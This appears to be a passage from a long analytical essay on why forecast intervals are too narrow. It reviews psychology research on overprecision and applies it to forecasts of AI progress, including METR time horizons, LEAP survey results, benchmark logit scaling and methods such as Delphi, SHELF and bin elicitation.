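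Anchoring on a best guess would explain why intervals are narrow even when they are well centred. If so, stating the best guess first should strengthen the anchor and narrow the intervals further. Yaniv and Foster's experiments allow a rough check. One group of 43 students gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge quantities, while another 44 students gave a best guess for each quantity and then a plus-or-minus error. The two groups' intervals had nearly the same typical width and contained the true value 43% and 45% of the time.

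The comparison doesn't support the anchoring explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the second group had no stated probability to aim for and the first may have made guesses without stating them.

### A small sample from memory

Intervals can also be too narrow even when people process the information they have without bias. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses the population of Burma as an example. A person who doesn't know it may recall that Burma is in Asia, think of a few Asian countries whose populations they do know, and take the spread of those numbers as the range of plausible answers. In this model, the person describes the remembered sample correctly but treats it as if it included all the relevant countries.

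A small sample usually has less spread than the population it came from, and its centre is usually somewhat off. Suppose someone recalls four cases from a normal distribution and gives the sample mean plus or minus 1.645 sample standard deviations as a 90% interval. That interval would be correct if the sample's mean and standard deviation matched the population's. The person calculates the standard deviation, $s_n$, by dividing by the number of cases, $n$, instead of $n - 1$.

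A new case $y$ differs from the sample mean $\bar{x}$ partly because cases vary and partly because the sample mean is itself uncertain. The variance of the difference is therefore $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$, where $\sigma$ is the population's standard deviation. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation instead of the true one gives a Student t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, written $T_{n-1}$ below:

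$$P\left(|y-\bar{x}| \le 1.645\,s_n\right) = P\left(|T_{n-1}| \le 1.645\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}}\right).$$

With four cases, the limit on the right is 1.27 and the probability is about 71%. Most of the shortfall from 90% comes from the interval's width. If the person had the correct centre but still took the spread from the four cases, coverage would be 75%, so the error in the centre accounts for the other four points. The interval would have to be about 1.85 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

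The calculation is even simpler for someone who wants to be certain and gives the lowest and highest of the $n$ values they can recall. A new case is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when ranked with those values, and it falls outside the range if it ranks first or last. Coverage is therefore $(n-1)/(n+1)$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

| Cases recalled | Coverage of the "90%" interval | Coverage of the lowest-to-highest range |
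|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 33% |
| 4 | 71% | 60% |
| 8 | 81% | 78% |
| 20 | 87% | 90% |

Hansson and colleagues tested another consequence of the model. The share of a small sample that falls inside a given range is a nearly unbiased estimate of the share of the population that does. People should therefore be much better at judging the probability that someone else's interval is correct than at producing their own. In the experiment, 20 students produced intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, and another 20 judged the probability that those same intervals were correct. The second group was overconfident by only about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the first. When its members then produced their own intervals, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

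The model had predicted almost no overconfidence for the judges, so it doesn't fully explain the results. Hansson and colleagues suggest that people in both groups may have recalled some of the same countries, in which case the judges' samples would have repeated the first group's errors.

The finance executives' intervals are harder to explain with this model. If a forecaster recalled two random years of stock returns and calculated 80% intervals from them in the same naive way, the intervals would average about 24 points wide and contain the actual return about 41% of the time. The executives' intervals were much narrower, although they presumably knew of more than two years of returns. Small samples may have contributed, but something else must also have narrowed the intervals.

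### Informative answers are more welcome than safe ones

People may give narrow intervals partly because they want their answers to be useful. In one study in Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". 90% preferred the narrower estimate, even though they knew the correct number was 159, which only the wider one contained.

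Yaniv and Foster explain narrow intervals as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Listeners judge accuracy by the distance from the interval's midpoint to the truth, divided by the interval's width. They also value narrowness for its own sake. Widening an interval lowers that ratio but makes the answer less informative, and beyond some point the loss outweighs the gain. The midpoint of the 140 to 150 estimate was 14 away from the truth, or 1.4 times the interval's width, an error most people could forgive.

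Forecasters also get credit for giving an informative interval sooner than for giving a correct one. A listener can see immediately that an interval is informative, but may wait years to learn whether it was right. *The boundary effect* (2018) notes that a wide range may look like the better forecast in retrospect, because it can cover many outcomes. By then the forecaster may have little to gain from having given it.

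The best evidence that this affects the people who give intervals, as well as those who hear them, comes from Yaniv and Foster's later experiments, where the instructions made little difference. One group answered as though a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing from scales marked in units such as decades or centuries. Another group was asked for 95% intervals. The typical width of the intervals didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Students in both seem to have used width to signal roughly how large an error to expect, since their intervals were wider on the questions where their errors were larger.

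The median student in the 95% group would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. With a 43% hit rate and normally distributed errors, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough. But the errors had much heavier tails, and in 5.5% of cases the true value was more than ten interval widths from the midpoint.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) add that the conflict depends on how much a person knows. Someone who knows enough can give an interval that is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful, but anyone else has to give up one of the two, and their respondents often gave up safety. Some avoided the choice by answering "don't know" when they were allowed to. That may be one reason the AI Digest's participants, who could leave intervals blank, did better than Carlini's readers, who couldn't.

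*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post written with Matthew Mandelkern, argues that such narrow answers can be reasonable. Asked when they will arrive for dinner, people say "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8" would be safer but useless. A commenter replied that people are only being asked to widen their answer when someone requests a 90% interval, not to use such intervals at dinner. The reply seems right about calibration. But if the post is right about the cause, a forecaster can privately hold a sensible range of uncertainty and still state a narrower one. That isn't possible if the interval is a faithful report of a small remembered sample.

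### Confidence in one story

A forecaster may also base the interval on one plausible causal story. They look for evidence that fits the story and then estimate how much the outcome could vary if it is true, so the interval leaves out the chance that the story is wrong.

Suppose a forecaster expects existing methods to improve a benchmark score steadily, to about 40% next year with a standard deviation of 8 points. Their 80% interval runs from 30% to 50%. But the evidence also supports a 30% chance of a new training method that would bring the score to about 65%, with the same standard deviation. The interval covers 80% of outcomes without the new method, but only about 3% with it. Its overall coverage is 57%, and most of the outcomes it misses are above 50%.

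The arithmetic is sound, but psychologists have had little direct evidence that people do this. Sieck and colleagues (2007) call the evidence linking overconfidence to a search for confirming information "rather lacking". They suggest that researchers may not have looked for it because they treated overconfidence itself as a sign of biased searching, which is circular.

### Do experts do better than novices?

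On the sampling account, people who know more cases should be better calibrated, at least if they use them. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv tested this in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* (2008). They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 quantities. Half were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was the expert on one set and the novice on the other. This separated the effect of knowledge from other differences between students and professionals.

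On questions with percentages as answers, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, which nearly cancelled the advantage. On questions about quantities such as revenues and numbers of employees, the experts' intervals were again better centred but no narrower than the novices', and they contained the truth somewhat more often, 43% of the time against 36%.

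The sampling model can produce the pattern on the percentage questions if experts recall better cases but not more of them. In the worked example, coverage depends on the number of cases, not their spread. An expert who thinks of four closely similar cases will give a narrower, better-centred interval than a novice who thinks of four loosely similar ones, but both will have 71% coverage. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) provide some support for a limit on the number of cases. In four experiments on point estimates, they predicted people's answers better by assuming that people used a small sample, limited by short-term memory, than by assuming that they had stored the whole distribution.

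The participants in this study had only modest expertise. Students knew more than outsiders about San Diego's campus, but they didn't routinely estimate figures such as its share of biology majors. McKenzie and colleagues also review studies of people making estimates closer to their normal work. Professional currency forecasters made better point predictions than amateurs, but both groups' 90% intervals contained the true value between 40% and 56% of the time. Auditors did far better when they estimated account balances. Their 98% intervals contained 93% of the true values, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. But the auditors had received detailed training in probability distributions and could revise their answers after consultation, so their experience may not have been the reason.

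People who rely on experts seem to expect much more of them than they deliver. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students correctly expected the experts' intervals to be narrower and better centred than the novices'. But they overestimated how often the experts' intervals would contain the true value, predicting about 75%. Their estimate for novices, 48%, was much more accurate.

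### Is the effect a product of the questions?

Some psychologists have argued that the experiments exaggerate overconfidence because of the questions they use. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people rely on cues that usually work. A person who assumes that a country's capital is its largest city will usually be right, but not on a quiz full of exceptions such as Canberra and Ottawa. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that belief in a general overconfidence bias persisted partly because researchers attended selectively to particular data sets.

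This debate was mostly about general-knowledge quizzes in which people choose an answer and say how sure they are. The objection is weaker for intervals. Hansson and colleagues drew their countries at random from a list of 188, and people's intervals were still much too narrow. Ben-David and colleagues asked the same question every quarter, so they couldn't have picked the surprising ones. The decade they studied included two severe market falls, but coverage was well below 80% even in the calm years.

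The response format matters more. The post written with Mandelkern cites an experiment in which people gave 80% intervals in one of two ways. The intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave both ends together as a range, and 57% of the time when they gave each end as a separate estimate with its own probability. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* found that people who drew a whole distribution on a screen did better than those who answered standard questions. If the same knowledge can yield such different intervals, some of the narrowness must arise when people turn what they know into two numbers.

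The question format can't explain all of the narrowness, since 57% coverage is still well short of 80%. The finance executives also gave the two ends of their intervals separately, each with an explicit 1-in-10 chance that the outcome would fall beyond it, and their coverage was only 36%. Intervals that are too narrow because of the format are also as harmful to people who use the forecast as intervals that are too narrow because of what the expert believes. Surveys of AI experts mostly ask for quantiles too, so their published forecasts already include any effect of the format.

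## What makes AI progress hard to bound?

The habits that make people's intervals too narrow affect forecasts in every field, but AI adds uncertainties that even a forecaster without those habits would have to allow for. The largest is usually the growth rate. Many measures of AI ability have grown roughly exponentially, but the records fit several quite different rates, and a small difference in the assumed rate becomes a large difference in predicted ability after a few years.

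### The growth rate

Suppose a measure of AI ability follows a straight line on a log scale, where each unit is one doubling. Individual results scatter around the line, because a strong model comes out early or a measurement runs high. Call the standard deviation of this noise $s$. The forecaster may also have the wrong slope. If $g$ is the standard deviation of the growth rates that the evidence allows, in doublings per year, an error of that size in the rate becomes an error of $T \times g$ doublings after $T$ years. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the forecast should have

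$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{s^2 + T^2 g^2}.$$

A forecaster who fits a trend line and draws a band of noise around it treats the growth rate as known, and so leaves out the error that comes from uncertainty about that rate. This matters little over a few months, but the omitted error grows with the forecast horizon $T$, while the noise stays the same size.

This illustration uses 0.4 doublings for $s$ and 0.9 doublings per year for $g$. The value of $g$ is roughly the spread in growth rates if doubling times of seven, four and three months are equally likely. Multiplying and dividing the median by the factor in the table gives an 80% interval. The last column shows how often the fixed-rate interval would actually contain the outcome.

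| Years ahead | Factor, rate fixed | Factor, rate uncertain | Coverage of the fixed-rate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 25 | 11% |

Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a similar result for the costs of many other technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*. In their model the noise accumulates too, so the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to $\tau + \tau^2/m$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps ahead and $m$ is the number of past steps used to estimate the trend. The squared term comes from error in the estimated growth rate, and it becomes the larger term once $\tau$ exceeds $m$. The model assumes that the true rate never changes. If it can change, a longer record helps less, because the older data may reflect a rate that no longer applies.

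In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) make a forecast that includes uncertainty about the growth rate. They placed AI systems on a single scale of ability and estimated that the best systems improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this for three years, they got a time horizon of 17 weeks of work, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is about 11.5 times the bottom. By their own formula for converting ability into hours, uncertainty about the growth rate alone produces a factor of about 11.4. So the interval is wide, but it seems to include almost no allowance for noise or a change in the trend, though Ho and colleagues do warn that the extrapolation could fail.

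### LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon

LEAP's eighth survey round, in April and May 2026, included a question where different growth rates led to visibly different answers within months. It used METR's 80% time horizon, a stricter version of the 50% horizon that Cotra had forecast. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its software tasks. For each AI system, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to this time. The 80% horizon is the time at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

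According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Panelists forecast the longest one by the end of the year, a little over eight months away. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
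| 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| 3 months | 10.4 hours |

The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The expert median is exactly what the slowest of these rates gives, although individual experts may have reached their forecasts in other ways. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks into the forecast period, the record had risen about 84% of the way to the expert median.

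That was still the last result on METR's list in September, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published horizon. The year-end outcome is still unknown, but the panelists' median looks like it was in the wrong place. Whether their intervals were also too narrow depends on their other quantiles. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a personal LEAP forecast of 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, which Todd considered on track in October.

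Data available at the time implied a faster rate. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) notes that METR put the 80% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 25 minutes in August 2025. Going from 25 minutes to 1.5 hours by 20 April 2026 implies a doubling about every four and a half months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 5.3 hours at the end of 2026. This check is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

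The panel's longer forecast is harder to explain. Its members were asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months from 1.5 hours, it reaches eight hours in September 2027. Someone who held both expert medians would expect the horizon to double every seven months until December and then take about three years to double again. Medians come from different people's answers, so perhaps nobody believed exactly that. But the mismatch suggests that many experts either expected a sharp slowdown or answered the two questions without working out what one implied for the other.

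### Why the average of two trends came out low

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the 50% horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible 2024 doubling time at four months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024, 135 days for 2025 to that point and 210 days for the longer record. The two figures for 2024, four months and about six, lead to very different forecasts a few years out.

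Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments that progress would be much faster in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Given this evidence, a forecaster could sensibly doubt that the faster trend would last.

In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its older rate, so Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the two, as Todd says many forecasters' did. The faster trend continued, and these forecasts were too low. Todd adds that the forecasters also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

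The midpoint between the two trends may be a fair median, but a narrow interval centred on it will often miss the outcome whichever trend holds. From LEAP's baseline of 1.5 hours, the seven-month and four-month trends lead to 3.4 and 6.4 hours at the end of 2026, with a midpoint of 4.7 on the log scale. An 80% interval that allows only for the noise assumed earlier runs from 3.3 to 6.7 hours and contains the outcome about 56% of the time under either trend. Over two years, the trends lead to 16 and 96 hours, with a midpoint of 39. An interval of the same proportional width then runs from 28 to 56 hours, which is between the two trends, and has only about a 3% chance of containing the outcome under either.

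Averaging the trends doesn't by itself show a bias toward slow progress. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the midpoint would be too low about half the time, and low forecasts on a dozen benchmarks would all come from one wrong call about the trend. The avoidable error was to settle on a middle rate and then ignore the disagreement behind it.

Cotra did better on this point but was still too low. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explained that the long-run trend pointed to a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and that the median was higher because of uncertainty about the recent pace. Starting from the January record, a seven-month doubling time gives about 16 hours by the end of the year and a four-month doubling time gives about 37, close to Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. The interval therefore covered both known trends and left a 20% chance of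 anything faster. By March, Cotra was guessing that the true figure would pass 100 hours, which requires a doubling time of less than three months.

A second acceleration may have followed the first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

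The estimate surprised some of the forecasters who expected the fastest progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Less than three months earlier, they had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

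That is a serious failure in the upper tail if the 1.7 is right, but the 1.7 depends on METR's central estimate that the pace doubled and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. With the same share, the low end of METR's range gives about 1.2, which might not have been surprising. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in response to the report, and all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

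### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

Time horizons have no upper limit, but benchmark scores stop at 100%, so they can't grow exponentially for long. Ho and colleagues model the score $p$ of an AI system with ability $C$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ as an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(C-D).$$

The number $a$ depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The left side of the second equation is the logit of the score. Equal steps in ability produce equal steps in the logit but very unequal steps in percentage points. Starting from 2%, successive one-logit steps raise the score to 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75%, 89%, 96% and 98%.

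Benchmark scores rise fastest in the middle of their range because benchmark tasks vary in difficulty. When the score is near zero, almost every task is far beyond the system, and a small gain in ability brings only a few within reach. Around 50%, many tasks are just slightly too hard, so the same gain turns many failures into successes. Near 100%, only the hardest tasks remain unsolved. A small gain in ability raises the score about 13 times as much at 50% as it does at 2%.

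A second reason for the low forecasts is Todd's own tendency to read a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when on a logit scale it is about the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Treating all doublings as equal works well for low scores, where these two rises are 0.71 and 0.81 logits. It is inaccurate for higher scores, since going from 40% to 80% takes 1.8 logits.

The curve affects the width of an interval as well as its centre. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of one logit. With a median of 10%, the 80% interval runs from 3% to 29%, which is 7 points below the median and 19 above. With a median of 50%, it runs from 22% to 78%. A forecaster who puts the same margin above and below a low median leaves too little room for high scores, and results on new benchmarks such as FrontierMath have often fallen in that upper range.

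Uncertainty about the growth rate also looks different on this scale. Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2% and ability might grow by two to four logits a year. The score could be from 13% to 53% after one year, and from 53% to 98% after two. After three years, it would be 89% at the slow rate and almost 100% at the fast one. That range is only 11 points wide, even though the uncertainty about ability has tripled since the first year. At that stage the score is a poor measure of how capable the systems are, and a forecaster would need a harder benchmark to express uncertainty about ability.

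New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the curve. If all existing systems score near zero, forecasters can tell little about where the steep part begins or how steep it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The curve also may not run from 0% to 100%. Guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can keep the top score below 100%. A forecaster who uses the logit scale without adjusting for these limits will misjudge progress near both ends.

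### One advance, many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. The model gives each system a single number for ability, and on average this explains about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. If one number explains that much of the variation, anything that raises it will raise most scores together.

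Reasoning models are a recent example. Companies train these language models, largely by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before they respond. OpenAI released the full version of its first, o1, in December 2024. At its high setting, o1 scores 2.28 on the ability scale, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o, released that May. At the average rate of 0.55 units a year, the gain over those seven months would have been about 0.32, but it was 0.51. A forecaster who hadn't anticipated reasoning models would have underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and science all at once.

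Correlation between forecast errors matters to anyone who forecasts an average or index of many benchmarks. Suppose the errors on ten benchmarks have the same standard deviation, and those on any two have a correlation of 0.6. The error in the average then has a standard deviation 80% as large as the error on a single benchmark. A forecaster who treats the errors as independent will expect only 32%. Their 80% interval for the average would be about two-fifths as wide as it should be and would contain the outcome about 39% of the time.

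Scores on different benchmarks don't rise perfectly together. In Ho and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. The cause of a jump also affects which scores rise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that training by reward has produced its main gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. In METR's latest tests, the models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster should therefore expect strong correlation among automatically scored benchmarks and be less sure about work that calls for judgment.

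### When the measurements change

A forecast of a published score also depends on how the score will be measured. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records but concluded that the records couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. The sample was selected, so its percentages don't describe every release.

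Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample have both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) and a 50% time horizon from METR. Companies with closed models increasingly don't disclose compute, and none of the closed models released in 2026 in the sample has a compute figure. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate but no METR horizon. Predicting time horizons from training compute therefore means extrapolating from seven systems, mostly older ones, to models that lack one of the two numbers.

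Most of the available data come from METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Those 52 results share a set of tasks and a method of analysis, so an error in either could affect all of them. By Costa's measure of concentration, the evidence is less diverse than if two sources had each supplied half of it.

Benchmarks also change while forecasts are open. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio held across the whole range, a seven-month doubling time on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the AI systems. Some of the apparent acceleration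 could therefore come from the new tasks, although seven systems are too few to say how much.

The relationship between scores on two benchmarks can depend on the scale an analyst chooses. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. On the logit scale, score differences were nearly the same size on both tests (a ratio of 0.98), but the ratio was 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who extends a record from one test to the other has to choose a scale, and an interval around the resulting trend won't normally include the uncertainty about that choice.

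Hours of human work are also an uneven scale for AI capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This gives some support to forecasters who expected growth to slow once horizons passed half an hour, but the record 80% time horizon still doubled from 1.5 to 3.1 hours within weeks.

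Errors in the human task times seem to affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Much of that error would cancel in a question like LEAP's, because the baseline and the outcome come from the same source, but it would still matter to someone who needs to know how long a task AI can actually complete.

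METR's measurements have also become noisier as its tasks have become too easy. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it introduced in January. The result that made Cotra reconsider had a margin of 5 to 66 hours. On a log scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, more than twice the noise in the illustration at the start of this section. Cotra notes that the set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR has since added much longer tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

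Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts no longer reflect ordinary work. Naam compares 80% time horizons projected from METR's data with those OpenAI reports for its own internal tasks, and finds the projections 33 times as long. The ratio for Google is 41. Part of the gap may come from the statistical link to another index that the projections rely on. The tasks also differ. METR's have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years of progress at one doubling every seven months. A forecast interval wide enough for METR's next published figure could still be far too narrow for what AI can do inside a company.

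## Can the way a question is asked widen the interval?

Even careful forecasters have to reduce their thinking about growth rates and changing benchmarks to two or three numbers, and those numbers depend partly on how the question is asked. Researchers on expert judgment have addressed this step through protocols and question formats. Protocols organise the whole exercise, including when experts see one another's answers. Question formats change what each expert fills in, and most of the experiments on interval width have tested these.

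### What experts do in Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Delphi, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, is the oldest of the main protocols. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. In the first round, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary with statistics and comments, and the experts revise or confirm their answers, often without meeting. According to *Exploring Developer Experience Factors in Software Ecosystems* (2025), a software-engineering study that used the method, two or three rounds are typically enough for consensus.

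In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet with a facilitator. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe the steps in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. The experts first learn to express beliefs as probabilities and practise on a toy problem. They also state any vested interests and the evidence they are using. Each expert then gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles. The facilitator asks for these values in an order intended to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. The facilitator then fits a curve to each expert's values and shows the curves to the group.

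After discussing their differences, the experts have to agree on one distribution. They may never come to believe the same thing, so the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator then tells the group what the agreed distribution implies, such as the chance of exceeding some value, and the group can adjust the distribution.

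IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how the non-profit SaferAI uses it. Each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone. A facilitator then leads a discussion focused on the quantities the experts disagree about most. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first, and the analyst combines the estimates by formula.

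Disagreement that remains after discussion can affect the width of the final forecast, and the protocols handle it differently. A SHELF group has to express it within one curve, while an IDEA analyst keeps the separate answers. Many Delphi studies continue until most of the disagreement is gone. In *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), the researchers planned further rounds only if the experts' ratings had an interquartile range above 1 or a standard deviation above 1.5. A forecasting panel with a similar rule would continue until its members agreed, even if the evidence supported a wide range of answers.

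### Other ways to ask for a range

McKenzie and colleagues summarise research showing that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time when the question has no special format. The simplest change is to ask for each end of the interval separately. Soll and Klayman asked for a number that the true value had a 90% chance of exceeding, and then for one that it had a 90% chance of falling below. This is meant to make people search their memory twice and recall more of what they know.

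Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the benefit of asking for each end of the interval separately as slight, but it appears larger in the coverage figures given earlier. The 80% intervals had 39% coverage when people gave a single range and 57% when they gave the ends separately. If errors follow a normal curve, that gain corresponds to intervals about 55% wider. They would have to be another 62% wider to reach 80% coverage.

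Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested a format that covers every possible outcome. They divided the scale into bins and had people give each bin a probability, with a total of 100%. To find a 90% interval, they started from the likeliest bin and added neighbouring ones until they reached 90%, using part of the last bin if necessary. Across three experiments, the bins produced much better coverage than ordinary 90% intervals:

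| Quantity | Ordinary 90% interval | 90% interval from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 54.3% | 76.9% |

The temperature results are weaker evidence than they look. All 103 people in the first experiment were forecasting temperatures that turned out to be between 67°F and 73°F, so the experiment tested their forecasts against little more than one outcome. The third experiment, with 334 people and 16 presidents, is a better test. In that experiment, the bins doubled the average interval width from 18 to 36 years.

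The Pittsburgh experiment also included separate questions for the 5th and 95th percentiles. These gave intervals that averaged 33 degrees, compared with 24 for the ordinary ones, but both had the same coverage. A few very wide answers raised the average without capturing many more true values. Asking for the ends separately therefore doesn't reliably improve coverage.

One drawback of bins is that their size affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, people with twenty bins used more of them than people with ten (6.4 against 4.2 on average), but still covered a narrower range of temperatures. A survey that offered bins of 20 percentage points for a benchmark score would probably get wider intervals than one that offered bins of 5, even from the same experts. Some of the extra width may therefore come from the layout of the form. But bins also require forecasters to give a probability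 for scores of 70% to 80%, which three quantiles don't.

Haran and colleagues also found that people gave wider ordinary intervals after working with bins, about 21 years wide compared with 16 for people who hadn't used them yet. This effect was small compared with the 36-year intervals that the bins themselves produced.

Another approach is to have people judge how likely a given interval is to contain the answer instead of producing an interval themselves. This made the students in Hansson's experiment less overconfident, and Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) describe the same effect in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) developed a procedure that adjusts the interval until the person's probability matches a target. If the target were 80%, a forecaster who gave a range of 35% to 45% only a 50% chance would see wider ranges until they gave one an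 80% chance. The procedure reduced overprecision, but people went back to narrow intervals when they returned to producing their own.

The four-step question asks experts how confident they are in an interval they chose themselves, whereas the usual three-point question sets the confidence level in advance. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then asked how confident they were that the true value lay between the limits.

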